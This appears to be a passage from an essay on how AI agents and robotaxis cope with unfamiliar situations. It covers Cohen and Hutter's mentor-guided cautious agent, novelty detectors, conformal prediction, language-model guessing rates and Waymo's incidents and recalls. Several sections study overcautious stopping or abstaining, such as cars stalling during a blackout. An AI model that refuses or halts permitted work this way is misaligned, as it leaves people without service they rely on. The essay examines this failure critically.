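3. For each possible way of acting, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of the remaining models predicts. It prefers the way of acting for which this lowest figure is highest.
4. It estimates what the mentor would achieve, using a world-model and a model of the mentor drawn at random according to their weights. If this beats its own cautious figure by more than a random margin, or if its own figure is zero, it lets the mentor decide.

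The third step is maximin applied to models. The threshold keeps the agent from worrying about every conceivable disaster, as pure maximin would.

The main guarantee concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as a robot driving into a river. The chance that the agent will ever be the first to cause it, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*).

Here *w* is the agent's starting weight on the true world-model. The number *c* compares *w* with the starting weight of a "doomed" copy of that model, which is identical until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever.

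The proof depends on this doomed copy. As long as *E* has never happened, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them, and the copy keeps its share of the weight. If *β* is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. The worst case for any action that causes *E* is then zero, so the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. The designers don't have to name *E*, because the set includes everything that programs of a certain size and speed can describe, and so contains a doomed copy for every event of a suitable kind.

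The agent can still learn to do new things, because the mentor can do them first. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, and the agent outperforms the mentor because it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

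### What the guarantee requires

The theorem requires the true world-model to be in the agent's set. The mentor must also be safe, because the guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions, and an accident that has happened once is no longer unprecedented. Finally, a program must be able to recognise the event from the agent's record of its actions and observations, so the theorem doesn't rule out a delivery robot without a thermometer setting off in frost.

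The threshold *β* may need to be very close to 100%. If the true model starts with a weight of one in a thousand, and its doomed copy with a thousandth of that, the copy's weight, *c* × *w*, is one in a million. To keep the chance of causing the event below 1%, the designers would have to set *β* at 99.999999%. At 95%, the formula gives an upper limit of 50,000, which rules nothing out because a probability cannot exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long period of supervised practice first, which would raise the weight of the true model.

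The agent's biggest drawback is that it needs too much computation for anyone to run it with a rich set of models. Cohen and Hutter offer it as a guide for practical approximations. Their results about performance also hold only in the limit, so they don't show how many questions the mentor might have to answer before the agent performs well. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), part of a small body of later work on agents with mentors, Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can approach the best possible reward with an imperfect mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

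### When caution does harm

An agent that avoids everything new may never do anything useful. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 experiment by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their own agent avoids this problem only because someone else is willing to try new things.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent without a mentor. The agent can either act, for a reward of at most 1 and an unlimited possible loss, or abstain and get 0. If some situations resemble those it already knows how to handle, it can learn by cautiously extending what it does. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely, and its average shortfall compared with the best policy never shrinks to zero. The paralysis objection is therefore correct in this case, and a better rule would not fix the problem. The agent needs outside help, prior knowledge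 or permission to take some risks.

Abstaining is also rarely worth exactly 0. A delivery robot that stops whenever it is unsure may block a wheelchair user or fail to deliver someone's insulin. Popper, Lempert and Bankes observe in *Shaping the Future* (2005) that uncertainty often leads people to do nothing or to make the long-term outlook worse. The remedy is to treat doing nothing as another row in the table, with its own good and bad results, so that a cautious rule does not automatically favour it.

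A follower of Savage could go further and say that none of these special rules is necessary. If unfamiliar things are often dangerous, a sensible prior (the probabilities one starts with) should reflect that, and expected value will then produce as much caution as the facts justify. The robot that met lava took the direct route when it treated the values −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely. Suppose its designers had instead given them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, assuming that unfamiliar ground is more often bad than good. The direct route would then be worth −9 on average and the detour −8, so the robot would walk round the lava without any worst-case rule.

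This reply is largely right. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee depends on a prior too, since *w* and *c* are starting weights. Expected value also weighs a danger against what the agent would gain by running the risk, which maximin never does. But it is only as reliable as the estimates for harms that nobody has experienced. Suppose the robot firm estimates from its log that 1.2% of incidents will be of a new kind. If a new kind of incident costs $500 on average, the firm should allow $6 for every incident, new or familiar. If one in a thousand of the new incidents kills somebody, and the firm counts a death as a loss of $10 million, it should allow another $120 for every incident. The firm can't tell which allowance is right from a log without any deaths. It could reasonably use averages for late parcels and damaged wheels, and require a person's approval before a robot tries anything new that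 might kill someone.

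## Detecting unfamiliar situations and failing safely

A robot can ask a person before trying something new only if it notices that the situation is new. It also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer, and some protection against the surprises it fails to notice. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made these problems a research programme in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), his presidential address to the main American association of AI researchers.

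### Dietterich's four ideas

Dietterich divided the history of AI into three periods. Until the early 1980s, researchers mostly studied settings they could describe completely, such as chess. They then turned to known unknowns, using probabilities to reason about things like a patient's hidden disease. He thought a third period had begun, in which AI systems would have to cope with things their models leave out.

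Dietterich argued that a complete model is impossible, partly because of McCarthy's qualification problem, and that it would be undesirable even if it were possible. This is because a program's error rate grows roughly with the complexity of its model divided by the amount of training data, so a model ten times as complex needs about ten times as much data to be equally accurate.

He listed four ideas for coping with an incomplete model:

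- Detect that the model is failing before acting on it.
- Model causes instead of correlations, because causes are more likely to hold in a new place.
- Use several different methods for the same job.
- Keep expanding the model.

The fourth idea has probably gone furthest. Dietterich complained that AI systems had "a model of almost nothing", which is not true of a language model trained on a large share of everything people have written. On the first idea, the US military research agency DARPA funded a programme called SAIL-ON, which separated three abilities: detecting a novelty, working out what it is, and adapting to it. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) tested what happens without adaptation. They ran ten fixed poker strategies under changed rules, such as a straight beating a flush, and 30 strategies for another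 game under 20 changes to its payoffs. Some strategies held up well and others collapsed. Theory has lagged behind. Wang's review of the field, *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning* (2025), finds that most methods rely on rule-of-thumb thresholds and lack formal guarantees.

### How a detector works

Dietterich's team trained a program to recognise 54 groups of stream insects from photographs. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other insects, and the program assigned each of these to one of its 54 groups. The team tried rejecting any picture on which the program had low confidence. When they set the threshold so that the two error rates were equal, the program wrongly rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and wrongly accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects.

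A separate detector can do better by scoring how unlike the training examples each input is. If the score is above a threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise, it passes the input to the main program.

The delivery robot could do this with its battery. Suppose the first tenth of a short trip uses 2 points of charge on a mild day, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The score is the distance from 2, divided by 0.5, and the threshold is 3. In frost the same stretch uses 4 points, which gives a score of 4. A robot that left with 30% charge now has 26% and needs only 4 points to get home, so it turns back. This works even if the engineers never considered frost. But the score can't detect hazards that don't affect the battery reading, such as a trench ahead.

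Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. Dietterich's group trained a detector on the letters A and B and tested it on the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Detectors have improved since then, but confident mistakes persist. Valdenegro-Toro shows that a network trained on handwritten digits gave very high confidence to some pictures of clothing and very low confidence to some digits.

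### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, a figure the firm might get by applying Turing's estimate to its log. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and 99,900 are familiar.

| Novel inputs caught | Familiar inputs rejected | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
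| 95% | 50% | 95 | 49,950 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The detector in the middle row raises about 54 alarms for every novel situation it catches. That may be worth it to the firm if each alarm takes a dollar's worth of a remote operator's time and a missed novelty costs thousands of dollars. The larger danger is that an operator who has dismissed 50 alarms in a row will dismiss the next one too.

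Novelties that affect many robots at once are easier to spot. If 20 robots set out on an ordinary morning, a 5% false alarm rate produces one alarm on average. Ten or more would happen by chance less than once in 50 million mornings, provided the false alarms are independent. Dietterich describes a similar method for a single machine, which compares its latest readings with an equal number of earlier ones. The comparison shows a change only after it has affected several readings, and by then some of the robots may be stranded.

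### What a detector cannot learn

More training data doesn't always help. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if some training method gets as close as one likes to the best possible detector, given enough familiar examples. The method has to succeed in every case within a stated range, whatever the proportion of novel inputs. They prove that no method can do this if the range includes all possible cases. The obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from a familiar source or an unfamiliar one. For the robot's battery gauge, the argument runs roughly like this:

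1. A reading of 30% appears on mild mornings and on frosty ones.
2. If frost is very rare, the best detector accepts the reading. If nearly every morning is frosty, the best detector rejects it.
3. The training method sees only mild mornings, so it gets the same examples in both cases and produces the same detector.
4. That detector does badly in at least one of the two cases, however many mild mornings it has learned from.

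Their longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves a similar result for detectors judged only on how well they rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. Ranking doesn't require a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold is not the cause.

Removing the overlap is not enough either, because something new may lie in any gap between the familiar examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if the detector can use as much data as each case requires. But they also find conditions under which it works. If unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance from familiar ones, the detector can accept anything within that distance of an example it has seen and reject everything else. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and its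 false alarms will become rarer as it sees more examples.

Detectors often succeed in tests where the unfamiliar inputs look very different from the familiar ones, as when the familiar pictures show animals and the unfamiliar ones show house numbers. But somebody has to choose how different an input must be to count as unfamiliar before seeing any unfamiliar inputs, and an unfamiliar trench may look very much like a familiar shadow. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, so a firm buying a detector should ask what its designers assumed about unfamiliar inputs.

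### When a guaranteed range stops being guaranteed

A machine can also attach a range to each prediction and ask for help when the range is too wide. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the early 2000s, produces ranges with a guarantee that holds for any model, good or bad. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, explain the simplest version. Suppose the firm wants a range that contains the true delivery time 90% of the time:

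1. Set aside 99 deliveries that played no part in training, and record how many minutes out each prediction was.
2. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, say 6 minutes.
3. For the next delivery, give the predicted time plus or minus 6 minutes.

If the next delivery comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The same guarantee holds for a poor model, but its ranges are wider.

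The second half of this argument fails in frost, because the error on a frosty morning is likely to be the largest of the 100. If frost comes on a tenth of mornings and the range always misses the true time on those mornings, it contains the true time only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time overall. Barber and colleagues prove a limit on this loss that also covers less tidy changes. It guarantees about 71% for a change of this size and nothing for a complete change. They recommend giving recent data more weight, which kept the ranges close to 90% on Australian electricity records, where the standard method fell far short. This works for gradual drift but not for the first frosty morning, when the firm has no data from earlier frosts.

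*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each diagnosis is can also break the guarantee, even if every individual case looks the same as before. It suggests collecting a new set of examples for each setting, which a hospital can do once it knows that something has changed.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured how the COVID-19 pandemic affected eight programs that made different predictions from the same supply-chain records. The programs learned from data up to February 2020 and set their prediction ranges using the first months of the pandemic. Lee then tested them on data from after July. The share of ranges that contained the true value fell by 0.1 percentage points for the least affected program and by 77.1 for the most affected. Standard tests for changed data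 flagged all eight programs, so they gave almost no indication of which ones had become unreliable.

A better clue was how heavily a program relied on a single input. The three programs whose most important input carried less than 30% of the total weight lost between 8 and 12 points. In the other five, that input carried more than 40%, and three of those programs lost over 70 points, though one lost almost nothing. Lee could compute this measure before using a program, but it worked much less well for neural networks than for the decision-tree method in the main experiment.

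### How often language models guess

A language model faces a simpler version of the problem when someone asks for a fact it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 2025) measures how models handle this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It reports that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

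The firm also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions that it fails to get right. The alternatives are to decline or to give a partial answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, and it amounts to how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis published these figures in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026):

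| Model | Month (2026) | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

This wide spread among leading models suggests that guessing depends largely on how developers train and configure them. The effort setting matters too, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives only 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

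A low rate doesn't make a model knowledgeable, because a program that always answered "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first overall on the same page, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it got about 12% wrong, which means it guessed on roughly half or more of the questions it couldn't answer. Suppose a more cautious model gets 60% right and guesses on 4% of the rest, getting 1.6% wrong. The cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than about 1.8 right answers do good, which is likely for drug doses but not for a pub quiz.

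This test covers known unknowns, so a model that readily reports that it can't recall a date may still fail to detect that its battery is cold.

### Margins and shared causes

Some surprises will get past any detector, so engineers also build machines to survive them. The simplest protection is a margin. Suppose the firm lets a robot leave only with twice the charge its trip should need. For a short trip that should need 20 points, the robot waits until it has 40, which is just enough to get there on a frosty morning. The rule also covers headwinds, worn wheels and causes nobody has imagined, provided they no more than double the battery use, but it doesn't help with trenches.

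In the firm's original table, a robot with a low battery and a short trip scored 7 on average by leaving at once and 6 by charging first, so keeping a margin lowered its average score by 1 point. If something unlisted strands the robot on a fraction *p* of these trips, leaving at once scores 7 − 27*p* on average. Charging first is better once *p* exceeds 1 in 27, or about 4%.

Redundancy means having a second part that can take over when the first one fails. If two parts each fail 1 time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together 1 time in a million. If 5% of failures instead have a cause that disables both parts, such as a cold night or a bug in software they both run, the chance of losing both is about 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, roughly 50 times as high. A third copy barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Cutting shared failures from 5% to 1% of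 the total reduces the risk almost fivefold.

Using different kinds of parts tends to help more than adding copies. Dietterich gives the example of SATzilla, a program for hard logic puzzles that picks a method to suit each puzzle. It solved 92% of a set of 1,490 puzzles within the time limit, compared with 80% for the best single method. A program can easily check whether it has solved such a puzzle, but robots can rarely check their conclusions so easily. If two cameras disagree about a dark stripe on the road, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. If both rely on software trained on the same pictures, they may also agree and be wrong.

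### Finding a safe state

A fallback works only if the machine can reach a safe state. A pavement robot can usually pull over and wait. In frost, though, a robot that left with 30% charge can travel only three-quarters of the length of a short trip, so it can get home only if it turns back within the first three-eighths of the route. It may pass that point before it meets a problem that would make it turn back.

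Stopping may also be dangerous. A robot halfway over a pedestrian crossing should finish crossing before it stops, and it shouldn't start unless it can finish. The problem is harder for robotaxis that stop in traffic. An airliner cannot stop in flight, so the airline has to plan a fallback before take-off. Regulators require a twin-engined airliner to stay within a set flying time of an airport it could reach on one engine.

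Just after a nuclear reactor shuts down, it still produces about 6% of its full heat, and pumps must carry that heat away. At Fukushima in March 2011, the reactors that were running shut down as intended when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then left only one of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators working, and three reactor cores melted. A single cause could disable nearly all the backups, and shutting down did not make the reactors safe without power to cool them.

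A detector is also less useful when stopping is dangerous. Suppose each of the 100 novel situations in 100,000 trips would cause an accident if the robot carried on. The detector with 5% false alarms misses 5 of them and triggers 5,090 stops. If 1 stop in 100 causes an accident, there are about 56 accidents in total, compared with 100 without the detector. If 1 stop in 50 does, there are about 107, and the firm would do better to switch the detector off.

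### Safety devices that cause accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in many ways and where one failure leads quickly to the next. He thought that small failures in these systems would combine in unforeseen ways, and that every added safety device creates more possible combinations. Adding two parts to a system of ten, for example, raises the number of pairs that can interact from 45 to 66.

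One of his cases is Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit. Its engineers had added zirconium plates at the bottom of the vessel to protect it if the fuel melted. In October 1966 a piece of plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Some of the fuel melted as a result, but nobody was hurt.

Engineers can reply that airliners have gained many safety devices since the 1970s, including ones that warn of nearby aircraft and high ground, and have become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimate that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better training and air traffic control also contributed, so these figures don't prove that every device helped, but they do refute the idea that adding devices must make a complex system more dangerous. Perrow's point is still a reason to count the accidents that a device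 might cause as well as those it prevents.

### Accidents that expose a gap in knowledge

The sociologist John Downer thinks some accidents would happen even in simple systems with careful staff. In a 2011 article, *737-Cabriolet*, he calls these epistemic accidents. They happen because engineers held a belief that was well supported but false. Tests of a design can be no better than the theory engineers use to decide what to test.

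Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. Boeing's engineers expected that a crack in the aircraft's skin would turn aside at a reinforcing strip, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. In April 1988, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up, and about five and a half metres of the cabin roof tore away in flight. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed with the other 94 people alive. Official investigators put most of the blame on the airline's maintenance, which had missed the damage. Their conclusion is compatible with Downer's, since better inspections might have saved the aircraft even though the theory behind the safety feature was wrong.

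The engineers answer that they learned from it. Regulators and manufacturers introduced stricter inspections of ageing aircraft and began to treat many small cracks as a danger in their own right. The fall in the death rate suggests that the industry has closed such gaps faster than it opened new ones.

Downer accepts that record and explains it in *Rational Accidents* (2024). In his view, airliners are safe because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them so much that most of the surprises have already happened. The Delta rocket, which grew out of an older design, fits this account. A new kind of machine has no such history, and a large software update can make some of the old experience irrelevant. A firm with slow pavement robots can build up experience while most surprises only delay a parcel. The operator of a nuclear reactor cannot learn that way and has much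 more reason to stay with designs whose failures are already known.

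## Driverless cars as a test case

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are new and lack the long history that Downer credits for the safety of airliners. They also work in an open world. Their record is unusually public because US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and passers-by film many mistakes that don't lead to a crash. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven more miles than any other American operator.

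### How the safety standard sorts scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with harm that a vehicle causes when none of its parts has failed. For example, a camera in perfect order may still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. For the delivery robot, the four groups might look like this:

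| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | full battery, clear street | low battery, blocked street |
| **Unknown** | a new style of lamp post | frost |

Engineers start with the known unsafe scenarios. They look for conditions that could trigger harm, such as low sun, then improve the design or restrict where the vehicle may drive, and test the result. To find unknown hazards, they use long drives on public roads, randomly varied simulations and reports from vehicles in service. Each discovery makes an unknown scenario known, and a successful fix then makes it safe. The manufacturer should release the vehicle only when it has evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

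Nobody can measure the unknown unsafe group directly. Its size also depends on how finely the engineers describe scenarios. "Road works" may be a known scenario even if a particular arrangement of cones is not. Similarly, the number of new incidents in the robot firm's log depended on whether the firm treated a brown dog and a black dog as different kinds.

### How many miles would be enough

Test driving is a slow way to show that driverless cars rarely cause deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock started from a US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

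That would show only that the cars were no worse than people. To measure a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's total grew from about 220 million miles in March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) to 271 million in June. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take more than forty years, although the fleet is growing. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

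Waymo's cars have now driven close to 275 million miles, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Human drivers at the national rate would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and such a small number varies too much by chance to support a comparison. Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to judge deaths separately.

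### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they give an answer sooner. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply roughly these counts:

| Kind of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
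| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury when vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from 58. If Waymo's true rate were high enough to expect nine, the probability of three or fewer would be only about 2%. Even nine would be 84% below 58. The company has an interest in these figures, but it takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA, publishes the data for others to check, and uses peer-reviewed methods.

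The figures for human drivers include drunk drivers and old cars, which favours Waymo in the comparison. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap, because an insurance study that Waymo cites found that its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than drivers of recent models. There are no public data for comparing Waymo with sober taxi drivers, which is the comparison someone choosing between the two would want.

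The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. It doesn't count cases where a car drives into closed road works without hitting anything.

### Miles driven by older software

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises another difficulty in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026): Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so versions no longer in use drove many of the 271 million miles.

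This matters more for rare harms than for common ones. Over 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes, so a new version no safer than people would soon be easy to identify. But human drivers would have only about two crashes with serious injuries over that distance, and a version exactly as dangerous as they are would have a 12% chance of having none.

Waymo replies that it tests every new version against its own safety criteria before release, and that recent miles make up a large share of the total because the fleet has grown. Both points are reasonable, but an average over many versions is better evidence that the company's methods have worked so far than that the latest version is safe.

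### The power cut of December 2025

Several of Waymo's best documented failures were not unknown unknowns, although a subtitle in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the cars as meeting unexpected situations "that they have no script to handle".

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out the traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in uncertain situations the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm their choice, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars that stopped where they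 were, some blocking intersections, until Waymo suspended the service.

A backlog can build quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and usually get two. If a power cut raises that to 15, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes.

A dark signal was therefore a known situation, and the cars mostly handled it well. The weak point was a link between things already on the list, since one power cut could make hundreds of cars need help at once. An engineer who tested one intersection at a time would have found no fault, much as the delivery robot's engineers missed the link between low batteries and blocked streets. Stopping to ask for help, which is safe for one car on a quiet street, added to the harm when many cars did it in a traffic jam. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip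 Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, found the scale of the disruption concerning.

According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo responded with an update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts. This should help in the next power cut. It would help less if an earthquake or a large fire caused the cars to request help for other reasons, or damaged the phone network they use to request it.

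### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account to the regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. The fault was in how the car responded to a hazard it had detected, so this was not an unknown unknown.

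Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and because Waymo owns its cars, it usually responds by changing their software or where they run. By the day of the recall, it had already stopped its cars from driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood. It was still working on a final remedy, and NHTSA, in its reply, told the company to describe it.

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had followed the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It suspended the service at about 11 a.m., but by then one car was blocking traffic at a flooded intersection and the water had disabled another. The first car had stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manholes. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded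 Oak Street*, reports that it occupied one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Unlike the car in April, which should have stopped and didn't, this one stopped, which probably protected it but held up everyone behind it.

Before the next storm, five days later, Waymo agreed to suspend its San Francisco service, according to St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*. Keeping the cars at the depot protects against far more kinds of trouble than any rule about water, including fallen trees and failures nobody has thought of. But it depends on a forecast, and it leaves passengers without a ride when they may most want one.

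California had already given its emergency services a similar power in the spring. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let officials order a company to move its fleet out of an area within two minutes. The officials don't have to explain the danger to the software, so the rules cover hazards that no engineer has listed, as long as a person notices them and the order gets through.

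### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of failures the following spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned road works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the road works or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

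The company stopped freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had sent every car new software. The update was meant to make the cars recognise road works better, rank them above other hazards, and slow down when they *might* be in a construction zone. The last change was the most promising because it doesn't require a car to classify every layout correctly.

Closed-lane incidents continued after the repair. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide as an interim measure, and on 19 November it filed two recalls that appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488. Claims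 Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy.

Road works are a very familiar hazard, so in the terms of ISO 21448 they were known and unsafe. But people arrange cones, signs and barriers in countless ways, and listing road works as a hazard does not teach a car to recognise every layout. Longo and colleagues would expect this kind of difficulty in an open world. It does not excuse the Phoenix incidents, however, because the closures were planned and somebody could have added them to the cars' maps.

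School buses are a simpler case. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars stopped, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that some set off again before the lights were off. Waymo updated the software late in 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, since most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. The fleet had grown, so more violations need not mean a higher rate per mile. Still, the situation was known and the rule was clear, and the update did not reliably fix the problem it was written for.

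### What a police officer wants

Two of the failures in late 2026 involved the police. In one, a car stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand, but failed to stay stopped when something briefly hid the officer from view, and there was a collision. An instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, but the latest camera image doesn't contain it, so the car has to remember it. Better memory also accounted for much of the improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The update may cover officers hidden by a passing lorry, but other problems remain, such as a member of the public waving cars through a red light.

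The other failure is the closest to an unknown unknown. In a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane of a freeway to hold back traffic, usually so that a crew can clear the road ahead. A Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past the police car and briefly drove on the shoulder before officers blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes being confused by a first traffic break after moving to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police car anyway. Hogan had no rule for the situation either, and relied on a general idea of what a police officer with flashing lights probably wants.

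Traffic breaks are routine in California, so they were not an unknown unknown to people who had driven there. Waymo had tested on the state's freeways for years, and its engineers may well have known about traffic breaks without giving the car a suitable response. The car also had less chance to learn on the spot than a program playing ARC-AGI-3, which can try a few moves to find out what an object does, because a robotaxi can't safely try to overtake a police car to find out what it means.

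The public might never have heard of some of these failures without the videos. After the power cut, a critique on the website of Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, argued that Waymo should disclose much more about its incidents. This would also help other companies, because one operator may already have recorded a problem that another has not thought of.

### How an average hides a weakness

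Waymo's good crash record and its strange mistakes are compatible, because an average gives little weight to situations that are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99.9% of miles are ordinary and 0.1% are unusual:

| Situation | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Unusual | 0.1% | 10 | 100 |
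| Overall | 100% | 4.0 | 0.7 |

In unusual situations, this robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as a human driver, yet it crashes 83% less often overall. It would lose its advantage only if unusual situations made up more than about 3.6% of its miles. An operator that takes its cars off the road in storms also keeps that share low, while human drivers still drive and have accidents in the rain.

People and robotaxis tend to make different mistakes. Speeding, drink and distraction cause many fatal crashes, mostly in situations the driver has handled hundreds of times. A robotaxi doesn't drink or look at a phone, so it can avoid many of these crashes without understanding anything unusual. Robotaxis tend to fail in unusual situations, such as at a police roadblock, which even a driver tired enough to run a red light would rarely try to overtake.

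Driverless cars with similar software can also make the same mistake. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may read it correctly, but seven Waymos entered closed lanes on the same day. Waymo could also update its whole freeway fleet in two weeks, which nobody could do for human drivers. But because the cars share software, a year with few crashes is weak evidence of how badly the fleet could fail in a single day.

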